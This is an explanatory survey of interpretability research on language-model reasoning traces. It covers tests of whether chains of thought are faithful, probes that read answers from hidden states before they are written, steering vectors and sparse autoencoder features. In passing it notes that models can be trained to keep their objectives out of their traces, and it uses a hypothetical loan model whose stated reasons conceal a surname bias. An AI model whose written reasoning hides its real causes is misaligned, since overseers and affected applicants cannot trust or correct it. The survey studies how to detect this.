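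Barez and colleagues give reasons to hold models to a stricter standard of faithfulness than people, and those reasons apply here too. A loan officer can't describe what happens in her brain when she reads a surname, and she may sincerely give a reason that was not her real one, but we can cross-examine her and check what she says against documents. Training can teach a model to keep its objectives out of its trace. We may also inspect a model's internal states, whereas we can't inspect an employee's at will. Barez and colleagues don't ask for every detail, and they accept a simplified causal model if it includes the important causes and relates them correctly.

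### Six questions and how to test the answers

A full account of how a model wrote a trace would have to answer six questions. The table pairs each question with a test, using the loan system as the example.

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Why did the model write this step and not another? | Change only the supposed reason, such as the name, and compare how often each rule appears. |
| How did the network compute the step? | Copy the hidden states that supposedly carry the choice from a Yusuf run into a Whitfield run, and see whether the rule changes (activation patching). |
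| Which earlier text does the step depend on? | Edit one earlier sentence of the trace, let the model continue, and see whether it writes the same rule. |
| What did sampling contribute? | Rerun the model from the same point with nothing changed, and count how often the rule comes back (resampling). |
| Where did the model learn the disposition? | Retrain without the suspected data or training stage, and see whether the name still matters. |
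| What will the model write on new questions? | Predict how often each rule will appear for unseen applications, then run them. |

An answer to one of these questions may leave the others open. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short function called randomNum(max, min). The model gave the wrong range of outputs in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b". The names "max" and "min" evidently caused the error. That is a good answer to "why this and not something else", but the researchers note that such explanations cover neither the model's internal computation nor the training data behind the behaviour.

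In another case from Karvonen and colleagues, a model converting code to MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave. It did the same with other MATLAB prompts, but never with R or JavaScript. They attribute this to a strong default for MATLAB. With this explanation we can predict when the sine wave will appear, but we would need to study the model's training to learn where the default came from.

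It is easy to overlook how much sampling contributes, because a single trace contains only the steps the model happened to draw. Suppose we run the Yusuf application 100 times and get 70 refusals, where the Whitfield application would get 20. At least 50 of the 70 refusals then depend on the name. The other 20 might have happened under either name, and a particular applicant can't learn from the percentages which group her refusal is in. Small samples add uncertainty. With 30 responses per prompt, the number Karvonen and colleagues used, an estimated rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. To allow for this, they counted an edit as effective only if it moved the rate by at least 50 points, and as ineffective only if it moved the rate by 15 points or less.

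They also excluded unstable behaviour from their evaluation, such as a story's main character changing from "Sarah" to "Anna" after a trivial rewording. That is reasonable when testing explanations of clear-cut behaviour. Someone explaining a whole trace can't discard its unstable steps so easily, because an unpredictable choice may determine everything the model writes afterwards.

Tests that alter a model's text or internal states also have weaknesses. Barez and colleagues warn that deleting or rewording a step can produce a trace the model would never have written. If the model then behaves differently, the cause may be the unusual text rather than the loss of the step. Changing hidden states can also alter more than the experimenter intended. Most methods for studying those states work on one token at a time, whereas a reasoning step usually runs over many.

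Retraining a large model to test a theory about its training is expensive, but the code-repair experiment is a small-scale example of such a test. Jia and colleagues kept the task and the reward the same and changed only how the models learned from their attempts. The lookup tables then appeared in the traces much more often, so the learning method had influenced what the models wrote.

Predictions need a baseline, because a capable observer can often guess what a model will do from the prompt and an earlier response. Karvonen and colleagues therefore ask whether an explanation improves the predictions of an observer who already has both. Even accurate prediction is not enough. A second copy of the loan model could forecast the frequency of each rule almost perfectly, and the bank would still not know that the surname was affecting its decisions until someone thought to change the surname.

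## What the model has already settled before it writes a step

An auditor at the bank might ask when the loan model chooses a rule. The model could choose it by the time it finishes reading the application and then simply apply it in the chain, or it could choose only as it writes the rule down. The finished chain would look the same either way, so researchers search the hidden states from before a step is written for signs of that step or the final answer.

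### How to train a probe

The usual tool is a probe, a small predictor that takes hidden states as input. To build one for the loan model, the auditor would run the model on several thousand applications, save the hidden state at the last token of each, and label that state with the rule the model then wrote. She would train the probe on most of these examples and test it on the rest.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, use one of the simplest designs. For questions with two possible answers, they average the hidden states that preceded each answer and subtract:

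w = mean(states before "yes") − mean(states before "no")

The probe scores a new question by how closely the model's hidden state points in the direction w. The reported AUC is the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

A probe's score means little without a baseline. If each surname appears on half the loan applications, always guessing the debt rule, which is more common, is right 55% of the time. A probe that detected only the surname and guessed the debt rule for Whitfield and the job rule for Yusuf would be right 75% of the time. If nothing else about the application matters, no probe can do better, because the rest depends on random draws the model has not yet made. A score of 75% would show that the hidden state contains information that predicts the rule, but that information could be just the surname.

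A large enough probe could also learn to solve the problem itself, using the information about the question in the hidden states, instead of finding a solution that the network had already computed. Researchers therefore keep probes small and run controls. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, retrained a probe on shuffled labels, tried it at random positions in the text, and added a known signal to the hidden states to check that the probe would find it. They also trained larger and larger probes to predict the answers to a set of puzzles from hidden states computed before the model began its chain, averaged over the lines of each puzzle. The larger probes only memorised their training examples. Accuracy on those examples rose from 30.0% to 95.9% as the probes grew, while accuracy on new examples stayed between 15.7% and 19.3%, which is about chance.

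### Looking for a plan

If a trace carries out a plan, the hidden states at its start should contain some of what comes later. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, looked for this in 12 tasks, from commonsense questions to competition mathematics. Their probe turns a hidden state H into probabilities for tokens:

H′ = GeLU((H + E)A)B

P = softmax(H′L)

The matrix A compresses the hidden state to 256 numbers, GeLU is a standard nonlinear function, and B expands the result back to the hidden state's original size. L is the model's output layer, which the researchers leave unchanged. E specifies which of the next eight tokens the probe should predict, and the researchers omit E when the target is the final answer.

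They studied Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model they had trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning. The smaller model wrote much shorter and more direct chains, so they treat its results as an upper bound on planning.

In the Parity task, the models must determine whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence, and they count through the sequence in their chains. When the smaller model had one digit left to count, the probe gave the eventual answer a probability of 0.51, about chance. After the last digit, the probability was 0.97. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 0.51 and 0.94. The whole sequence was in the prompt from the start, so the model could have looked ahead. In another task, the model had to determine whether a path connects two points, and the probe could read the answer only after the chain had traced a complete path or loop.

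On commonsense and general-knowledge questions, by contrast, the probe's accuracy rose within the first few tokens, although it stayed below the accuracy of the same model when told to answer without a chain. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal is a rough impression from pattern matching. The comparison between the two accuracies is only suggestive, since a probe may recover just part of what a hidden state contains. The researchers still found a use for the signal by having Qwen3-32B answer immediately when the probe was very confident within the first five tokens. The model skipped its chain on 16.2% of the commonsense questions and on none of the Parity problems, and its average accuracy over all the tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

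Xu and colleagues also looked for signs that the model had settled its steps in advance. In the smaller model, the probe's five best guesses included the actual token more than half the time for each of the next two tokens, but accuracy declined after that. On Parity, the probe could predict the length of the whole chain from its beginning. This isn't strong evidence of a plan, because a Parity chain grows with the number of digits in the question, so the probe only needed to detect the question's length. In the path task, where the chain's length depends on the route between the two points, the probe predicted the length poorly.

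These experiments are evidence against the idea that models work out the whole solution silently and then write it down. They are less informative about looser plans, such as a choice of procedure. Someone starting a long division knows the procedure but not the quotient, and a model could likewise have selected digit-by-digit counting while its hidden states contain no readable answer.

### Answers that form early

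In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), on multiple-choice exams. At each point in a trace, they predicted the model's final option in three ways. They used a probe that combined the hidden states of all the tokens so far. They also used forced answering, in which they cut the trace off and had the model answer at once. Finally, they had a separate language model, the monitor, read the text so far and name an option only if the trace had indicated one. Probes that used a single token's hidden state performed near chance, so the answer was not equally readable everywhere in the trace.

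On MMLU-Redux, a broad exam that mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the monitor could identify an option. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the rates at which the probe and the monitor improved was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the two figures were closer, at 0.435 and 0.227.

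In one example from Boppana and colleagues, the question was what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence in option B was over 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change. Boppana and colleagues call this kind of reasoning performative.

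A probe confidence of 90% does not always mean that the model has settled on an answer. On a question about Python, the probe's confidence in one option also reached 90%, but at step 38 the trace turned to a difference between Python 2 and Python 3, and the probe and the text both switched to another option.

Backtracking, sudden realisations and other changes of direction were also rarer when the probe's confidence was high throughout, making up 2.0% of steps in those traces and 4.5% in the others. Boppana and colleagues take this as a sign that such passages usually reflect real uncertainty. But they found no consistent order between the written change of direction and the shift in the probe's output. Depending on the model and the exam, the written change came first, came second, or had no clear relation to the shift.

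Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located the moment at which the answer forms. They cut each trace after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence in it, pᵢ. The "commitment boundary" is the sentence that produces the largest increase:

i* = the sentence i at which pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁ is largest

In mathematics traces from the small model gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so a single sentence usually accounted for most of the increase. The position of that sentence depended mainly on the model. A Gemma 4 model reached it after 13–23% of the trace, depending on the task, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Much of the text after it consisted of hedging and rechecking that hardly affected the forced answer.

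To test whether the two parts of a trace matter differently, they altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on problems from a mathematics competition. With 20% of the numbers altered, the model kept its answer in 61% of cases if the changes came before the boundary and in 95% if they came after it. With 50% altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. The comparison is somewhat biased toward their conclusion, because the model still had the intact earlier part when the later part was altered, but had nothing after the earlier part when that was altered. Some boundary sentences may also state the answer, in which case altering the number there would repeat the problem that Garcia found with answer lines. The later part also has some effect on the answer, since altering half its numbers changed more than a quarter of the answers.

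Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that forcing an answer can push a model to commit when it would otherwise have kept deliberating. They also excluded every question the model could answer correctly without a chain of thought, so their boundaries describe answers that formed during the trace. This fits the Parity result, in which the answer appears when the necessary work is done. Reasoning models often keep writing after they reach the answer.

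### A push in the "yes" direction

Cox and colleagues make the strongest claim that models commit to an answer before writing the first step. They studied five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, none trained for long reasoning, on four kinds of two-option question. They predicted each model's final answer from its hidden state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the chain. The AUC was at least 0.988 on questions about anachronisms and about acceptable behaviour, 0.808 to 0.961 on whether a sentence about sports was plausible, and only 0.688 to 0.878 on logical deduction, where the chain generally improved accuracy most.

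They then tested whether the direction w affects the answer by adding a multiple of w to the model's hidden states as it wrote, a technique known as steering. This flipped more answers than equally large pushes in random directions perpendicular to w. In one case, a model had correctly rejected a sentence about Lionel Messi as implausible. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and accepted the sentence. In other cases, the model stated true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

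These flips show that w affects the answer, but they don't show that the model had settled on an answer before writing the chain. The researchers applied the steering to every token the model wrote, including the answer, and they acknowledge that it may have favoured the answer word directly. They also suggest that w represents a general concept such as "implausible" rather than a particular answer. In the one reasoning model they tried, steering rarely changed the answer.

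Another of their experiments shows that models can have an answer available before the first step and still change it because of later text. They took questions that the models had answered correctly and replaced the chain with dots. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, this changed at most 20% of the answers, which suggests that the models seldom needed the chain. But when they substituted a chain that argued for the wrong option, every model changed its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions, where the probes were almost perfect.

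Researchers can also estimate by resampling how many problems a model has in effect solved before its first step, without reading any hidden states.

### The next name or the final answer

Han and colleagues raise a different objection, that an answer probe may seem to detect a decision when it has detected only the next word. A trace that compares several candidate answers names them, and just before each name, the hidden state must contain whatever the network needs to produce it. In their traces, a probe for the final answer was right 18.2% of the time 16 tokens before the conclusion named the answer, 39.3% four tokens before, and 85.7% one token before.

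To separate the next name a model writes from its final answer, researchers used DecisionDepth, a set of artificial puzzles in which every candidate appears once in the question and in the same role. They kept only traces that ended in the right answer. In each trace that named a wrong candidate before the right one, they took the token just before the first wrong name. At this position, the next name and the final answer always differ. They then trained two probes of the same design, one to predict the next name and the other to predict the final answer.

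For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next name was right 96.6% of the time and the probe for the final answer 22.1%. Chance is 23.4% for the next name and 18.6% for the final answer. It is higher for the next name because that name is always wrong, so a probe that had learned to exclude the right candidate would have one fewer to choose from. The gap between the two, after subtracting chance from each, is

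(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) = 0.732 − 0.035 ≈ 0.70

The controls support this result. The probe for the next name fell to 14.4% with shuffled labels and to 20.4% at random positions. When the researchers added a signal for the right candidate, at a tenth of full strength, to the hidden states, the probe for the final answer rose to 31.7%. That probe would therefore have detected a signal of that kind and size, but it could still have missed a weaker one or one that the network encodes differently.

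The order reversed in another experiment, which used Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on questions from the MMLU exam. The probe combined the hidden states of the whole trace so far, and the researchers tested it wherever the next option mentioned differed from the final one. The table gives accuracy above the baseline, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Next candidate | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
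| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 73.2 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 62.3 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 23.0 | 62.8 |

The Qwen3-8B result is hard to explain as the probe copying recent text, because the probe for the final answer was 40.2 points above its baseline even before the trace had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the right answer only 11.5%, so it was tracking the model's answer rather than the correct one. This agrees with what Boppana and colleagues found on exam questions.

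Han and colleagues don't know what caused the reversal, because the model, task, positions and probe all changed at once. They tried to run both Qwen models on both tasks with the same method, but the probe for the next name did not train reliably on DecisionDepth, so they report no comparison for that task. In an exploratory run, Qwen3.5-4B also favoured the final answer on MMLU at one of the two layers tested, which suggests that the choice of model is not the whole explanation. Their main precaution, which anyone using an answer probe can adopt, is to train a second probe for the next candidate at the same positions and check whether the final answer is still readable.

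### An agent's route through a grid

Researchers can also look for plans in agents by comparing an agent's sequence of actions with its earlier hidden states. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid with walls towards a goal. The prompt showed the whole grid. They trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves from the hidden states of three tokens, taken either just before the model began to reason or just before it gave its first move.

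The decoder predicted all ten moves at once, so it couldn't use its early guesses to make the later ones fit. The researchers also varied the decoder's size, expecting larger decoders to do consistently better if the decoder were solving the grid itself. A two-layer decoder did best overall, ahead of one with four layers.

This decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from hidden states taken before reasoning and 66.49% of the time from those taken after. The later states were also better for predicting sequences of up to four moves. For five or more moves, the earlier states were better, but the decoder got all five right in only 7.3% of cases. The accuracy of a separate probe for the contents of the grid fell from about 75% before reasoning to 60% after. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the hidden states from representing the grid and route broadly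 towards representing the next action.

The evidence for a stored route is thin. The baseline is random guessing, which gets one move in four right and five in a row about 0.1% of the time. But when the goal lies below and to the right of the agent, with no walls in between, only two moves are sensible, so a decoder given only the direction of the goal would predict the next move correctly about half the time. The hidden states before reasoning did contain the rough positions of the agent and the goal, so the decoder might have predicted likely moves from the direction of the goal, even if the model had stored no route.

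The decoder's accuracy after reasoning is open to the objection that Han and colleagues raise, since the model was about to write its move. It also shows how much a decoder can miss, because the decoder gets a third of the moves wrong even though the model by then gives its chosen move a probability close to 1.

### What would show a decision

A hidden state can contain a readable answer for several reasons. The model may be about to mention that answer, the question may suggest it at first glance, or some feature of the question, like the surname on a loan application, may predict it. To call the answer a decision, we would need evidence that this part of the hidden state helps determine the model's final answer.

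Han and colleagues tried to get such evidence but report that they failed. They pushed hidden states in the direction that should have made their probe favour a different candidate. As a check, they applied the same push where the model was about to write its answer, and the answer changed in none of 400 cases. Because the method failed even there, it cannot be used to test whether an earlier state matters, and they draw no conclusion from it.

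They then tried a cruder intervention. Just before the model mentioned one candidate, they replaced the hidden state at layer 20 with one from just before it mentioned another. The model named the other candidate 70.0% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no intervention. This suggests that the next name and the decision are separate inside the model, but does not establish it, because the researchers ran this test after the first one failed and had not set in advance how small an effect would count as none. They also point out that a hidden state just before a name must contain the information the network needs to write that name, so the swap's success is largely to be expected.

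A convincing test would start from two runs in which a probe predicts different answers at the same early point. The experimenter would copy the hidden states at that point from one run into the other, leave the text unchanged, and make no further changes while the model writes its chain and answer. If the early states hold a decision, the final answers over many continuations should shift towards the answer of the run the states came from. The experimenter would count changes in the next candidate separately, as Han and colleagues recommend. They would also need to show that the method works in a case where it clearly should, and set the smallest effect worth counting beforehand. They could then test how firm the decision was by inserting an argument for another answer, as Cox and colleagues did.

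Even this test could miss a decision spread over many tokens, because the model can still use the hidden states that the experimenter left alone. Arghal and colleagues had this problem with their grid agent. Replacing hidden states at a single layer, at the tokens that mark the start of the model's turn, did not change its moves. They could change its moves only by replacing the states at every layer at once, either at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the move.

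## How the model selects the kind of step to write next

Partway through an algebra problem, a reasoning model that hasn't determined its answer in advance might deduce another line, try a number to test a guess, write that it is unsure, or abandon its approach and go back. The trace shows where the model switches from one kind of step to another, but not what caused the switch.

Researchers usually look for the cause by searching the hidden states for something that accompanies one kind of step, such as backtracking. They then strengthen it artificially and see whether the model backtracks more often. This works well for controlling models, but it is less clear what we can learn from it about a model that nobody is steering.

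### A direction for backtracking

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied distilled models, which DeepSeek made by training smaller Qwen and Llama models on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They used GPT-4o to sort the sentences in the models' traces into six kinds: restating the task, deducing, adding outside knowledge, testing an example, expressing uncertainty, and backtracking. On 100 tasks, five distilled models averaged 27.6 sentences per response, compared with 14.4 for five ordinary models. A larger share of the distilled models' sentences expressed uncertainty, tested examples or backtracked. Restating and deducing took up similar shares in both groups, so the researchers built steering vectors only for the other four kinds.

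Their recipe is the difference of means, which Cox and colleagues also used to separate "yes" from "no". For backtracking, they collected traces on 500 tasks and found the passages labelled as backtracking. At a given layer, they averaged the hidden states of the token just before each passage and of the passage itself, using up to ten tokens. They then subtracted the average over the whole dataset and rescaled the result:

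u = mean(states around backtracking) − mean(all states)

v = u × ‖mean(all states)‖ / ‖u‖

The double bars mean the length of a vector. Suppose each hidden state contained only two numbers, and the average was (3, 4) over all tokens and (5, 4) around backtracking. Then u is (2, 0). The overall average has length 5, so v is (5, 0). Adding v to the hidden states while the model writes should make it backtrack more, and subtracting v should make it backtrack less.

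To choose a layer, the researchers used gradients to estimate how much adding the vector just before a labelled passage would change the probabilities of the next token. They picked the layer with the largest estimated effect, ignoring early layers where the vectors mostly reflected individual tokens. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, this was layer 12 for all four behaviours. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, it was between layers 15 and 18, and for a Qwen model with 14 billion, it was layer 29 for three behaviours and layer 24 for adding knowledge. The estimate counts any change in the next token's probabilities, so only steering the model can show that a vector makes its own behaviour more likely.

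On 50 new tasks, adding a vector increased the share of tokens in behaviours such as backtracking and expressing uncertainty, and subtracting it reduced that share. Venhoff and colleagues show the sizes of these changes only in a chart, but a later study that used their method as a baseline reports some figures.

The recipe does not establish what the vector represents. Backtracking passages often contain words like "wait", and the hidden state at a word differs from the average partly because of the word itself. The vector may therefore mix the word, whatever led the model to write it, and the model's state once it is already backtracking.

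### Splitting a hidden state into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks each hidden state into parts without using any labels. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, trained one on layer 19 of a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters. A hidden state x in this model contains 4,096 numbers. The autoencoder turns it into 65,536 feature strengths, f, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

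f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction belonging to one feature, so the rebuilt state x̂ is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus a constant. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖W_dec,i‖

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt state and the second penalises activity, which pushes the autoencoder to use few features at a time. On average, 85 of the 65,536 features were active for a token. The rebuilt states accounted for 84.2% of the variance in the originals, although the 2025 version of *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* gave the figure as 68.5%. Any analysis based on the features misses whatever they leave out.

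People then have to find the features they care about. Galichin and colleagues started from words that people use when thinking aloud, such as "perhaps" and "alternatively". They compared how often words appeared in DeepSeek-R1's traces and in reference solutions to the same problems, removed words that are common in books, and chose ten of the rest. They scored every feature with a measure they call ReasonScore:

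ReasonScoreᵢ = (share near the words) × Hᵢ^0.7 − (share elsewhere)

A feature's share is its average strength divided by the total for all features. "Near" means from two tokens before one of the ten words to three tokens after it. Hᵢ is 1 if the feature is equally active around all ten words and 0 if it is active around only one. A feature whose share is 0.4% near the words and 0.1% elsewhere scores 0.3% if it is equally active around all ten, but −0.1% if it is active around only one.

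The researchers examined the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to correspond to uncertainty, exploration or reflection. This procedure filters out features that detect one particular word, but not features that respond to the whole family of words. It will also miss a feature that controls backtracking but is active well before the model writes those words.

### What amplifying a feature did

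Galichin and colleagues amplified a feature by adding its direction, multiplied by twice the greatest strength they had recorded for it, to the hidden state. They first screened the 46 features on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Nine raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 had little or no harmful effect, and eight lowered it by up to four points. They then tested seven features more fully, taking the majority answer from four attempts. The table shows four of them, with accuracy in percent and average output length in tokens. AIME is a mathematics competition.

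| Feature amplified | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 length | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 3,900 | 53.3 | 12,400 |
| 4395 (reflection) | 95.4 | 4,100 | 56.7 | 14,700 |
| 16778 | 94.0 | 4,700 | 56.7 | 14,100 |
| 61104 (uncertainty) | 95.0 | 3,600 | 66.7 | 12,000 |
| 3942 | 93.0 | 3,400 | 56.7 | 11,100 |

According to the paper's summary, amplifying these features improves performance by 2.2% and makes traces 20.5% longer. Both figures are from MATH-500, but they come from different features. Amplifying feature 4395 improved performance by 2.2 points and made traces only about 5% longer, while amplifying feature 16778 made traces 20.5% longer and improved performance by 0.8 points. Amplifying the uncertainty feature gave the largest improvement on AIME and shortened the output, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that amplification improves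 performance by making the model deliberate longer.

The gains are also small in absolute terms. On MATH-500, the 2.2-point gain is 11 more correct answers, and the researchers had used the same problems to screen the features. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the increase from 53.3% to 66.7% is four more correct answers.

### Reasoning, or words that go with it?

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, suspected that many supposed reasoning features detect words characteristic of reasoning. They set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. It should be much more active on text with reasoning than on other text. Inserting typical reasoning phrases into other text should not activate it. And it should stay active when someone paraphrases the reasoning without changing the logic.

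They offer a mathematical reason to expect failures. Suppose every reasoning trace shares one cue, such as the word "wait", while the other features of reasoning vary between traces across many directions. In the simplified autoencoder they analyse, a penalty λ on activity reduces every component of the hidden state by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. If λ is 1 and the cue has a strength of 3, the cue is reduced to 2.5. If the other features also have a total strength of about 3 but spread over 900 directions, each component is typically around 0.1, so nearly all of them are set to zero and the autoencoder retains little besides the cue. The analysis assumes an idealised arrangement of directions that no real autoencoder has, and they present it as motivation for the experiments.

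For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning traces from ordinary web text. They found the tokens on which each feature was most active and inserted a few of those tokens into the web text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became noticeably more active, depending on the combination. For the distilled Llama model with the autoencoder from Galichin and colleagues, the share was 77% on one collection of traces and 59% on the other. All these figures include weak effects. When only large effects are counted, the shares for that autoencoder were 46% and 25%.

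Ma and colleagues then used Gemini 3 Pro to analyze 248 of the features that had passed the insertion test. For each feature, Gemini generated a hypothesis about what it detected and two kinds of counterexample: text that would activate the feature without containing reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning that would not activate it. Many features responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". None of the 248 met the conditions for a genuine reasoning feature.

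This is strong evidence that a feature shouldn't be labelled "reflection" just because it is active where a model appears to reflect. It doesn't directly test the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues selected, because Ma and colleagues chose theirs with a different score. Ma and colleagues also say that reasoning could be spread over many features, or combined with word detection in a single feature. A feature tied to "wait" could still affect the model's reasoning. Once "wait" is in the trace, a change of approach becomes a natural continuation, so a feature that makes the model write the word may cause backtracking without representing any judgement that something has gone wrong.

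### Steering five strategies

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the link between features and words in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*. They wanted to control five strategies: re-examining the problem, planning a sub-task, backtracking, verifying a result by another method, and exploring a hypothesis. They listed typical keywords for each strategy. They then estimated how much each feature raises each token's score by multiplying the feature's direction by the model's output matrix, and kept the features whose ten most-raised tokens included at least two keywords. This reduced tens of thousands of features to a few dozen.

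To rank the remaining features, they had the model continue 50 partial traces for 512 tokens, with and without steering by each feature, and GPT-4o judged whether the steered version showed the strategy more clearly. They then tested the best feature for each strategy on 400 new traces, half from AIME and half from the GPQA science questions, and three language models judged the results by majority vote. The table shows how often steering succeeded, averaged over the five strategies and two models with 8 billion parameters.

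| Method | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the scores of the keywords directly | 41% | 49% |
| Inserting a written instruction into the trace | 43% | 51% |
| Difference-of-means vector | 62% | 72% |
| Autoencoder feature | 76% | 87% |

The difference-of-means vectors follow the method of Venhoff and colleagues, so these results partly make up for the missing effect sizes. For backtracking on AIME in the distilled Llama model, the vector succeeded 67% of the time and the autoencoder feature 69%. The gap was much larger for verification, where the vector succeeded 48% of the time and the feature 76%. Fang and colleagues explain the gap by noting that passages showing one strategy usually contain others, so the average picks up several at once. They also used their features to redirect models that had gone wrong, which raised accuracy by 7 percentage points.

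The first row of the table is evidence against the objection that the features work only by promoting a handful of keywords, because promoting those keywords directly didn't work as well. But Fang and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the last layer of each model, where almost no computation remains before the model picks its next token. Adjusting a feature there can do little except change which words are likely. Presumably it changes the odds of many words at once, in a more natural combination than a short list of keywords, and the strategy develops from the resulting text. If so, the features are good for making a model start a strategy, but they come too late in the network to explain why it would start one by itself.

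### Do kinds of step look different inside the model?

A third line of work tests whether a model's hidden states distinguish between kinds of step, without altering the model's behaviour. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) divides traces on mathematics and theorem questions into eight operations, including extracting information from the problem, breaking it into parts, recalling a formula, deducing, calculating and giving the final answer. Backtracking and expressing doubt are not among the eight. GPT-5 assigned the labels, which matched the majority view of human annotators for 64 of 84 passages.

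For each operation, the researchers again computed a difference of means, but first compressed the hidden states to seven dimensions chosen to separate the labels. They scored new passages by how closely the passages' hidden states pointed in that direction. For Qwen3-8B, the AUC averaged 0.937 across operations. A classifier given only the passage's position in the trace reached 0.718, and one given only which words it contained reached 0.849. For Gemma4-31B, the three figures were 0.899, 0.751 and 0.802. Separation was best in the middle layers.

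Some other checks make it unlikely that the probes were responding only to particular words. The probes still worked on passages containing vocabulary typical of a different operation, with an AUC of 0.919 for Qwen3-8B. The same common token also had different hidden states in different operations, mainly in the middle and later layers. The probes identified operations that the model carried out wrongly almost as well as correct ones (0.955 against 0.971), so they were not just detecting sound reasoning.

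However, GPT-5 assigned every label from the text, so the text contains whatever information the labels depend on. A classifier that uses only which words occur is a weak baseline because it ignores their order and context. Hidden states come from a network that has processed both, so they should be expected to predict the labels better. The comparison shows that the model represents the kind of step it is writing, but most of the measurements come from the middle of a passage, when the model has already begun the step.

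Jeong and colleagues fed finished traces back through the models and prevented the first token of a passage from drawing on the 30 tokens before it. The hidden state at that token then pointed less strongly in the direction of the passage's operation, so the preceding text helps establish what kind of step the model is entering. But the researchers kept the text fixed, so the experiment cannot show whether the model would have chosen a different step. They also did not try to steer the model with their directions.

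### The first token

Sometimes a single written word determines the style of a whole trace. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) studied distilled DeepSeek models, which had learned from the output of both DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. V3's output goes straight through a solution, while R1's includes checks and backtracking. The distilled models can write in either style, and the researchers found that they usually commit to one at the start.

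Researchers fixed the first token of the trace and let the model write the rest, using the same question each time. Beginning with "Okay" or "Alright" consistently led to long traces with checking and backtracking, and to better results on mathematics benchmarks. When the trace began with "To", the model tended to proceed straight to an answer. This is a cleaner intervention than changing hidden states, because the altered text is usually something the model could have written itself.

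The models often chose a mode that didn't suit the task. When asked for 6 + 3 in base 7, where the answer is 12, they tended to work straight to an answer, and forcing the trace to start with a word such as "Okay" improved accuracy on such problems by up to 60%. When asked for the capital of France, they tended to write a long trace that made them less accurate, and forcing a start such as "To" helped. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the choice of mode depends more on irrelevant features of the wording than on the structure of the problem.

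The evidence is firmer for the first token's effect on the mode than for how the model chooses that token. Forcing the first token shows that it strongly influences the mode. The poor match between mode and task shows that the model doesn't choose its first token by estimating difficulty well, but it doesn't by itself show which words in the question affect the choice. If a model gives "Okay" and "To" similar probabilities, the random draw decides the mode.

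The mode the model didn't choose remains available. Nguyen and colleagues took small models that they had trained further on mathematics and chose the first token from the eight most likely candidates with equal probability, instead of using the model's usual probabilities. Given many attempts at each problem, the models solved more problems this way than with ordinary sampling. This also worked better than making every token more random, as we would expect if the first token matters more than most.

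### What successful steering shows

If we computed a difference-of-means vector for the job rule in the loan model and added it to the hidden states for the Whitfield application, the model would probably write the job rule much more often. That would show that the direction can cause the choice, but not that the surname Yusuf normally acts through it. The name might affect an earlier part of the computation, or different features that lead to the same words.

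Adding a backtracking vector also replaces whatever normally makes the model backtrack. The usual trigger might be a detected contradiction, a low estimate of success, the length of the trace so far, or just a habit of writing "Wait" after an equation. Any of these could lead to the same few words, and a vector that promotes those words would work in every case, so its success doesn't show which trigger is the usual one.

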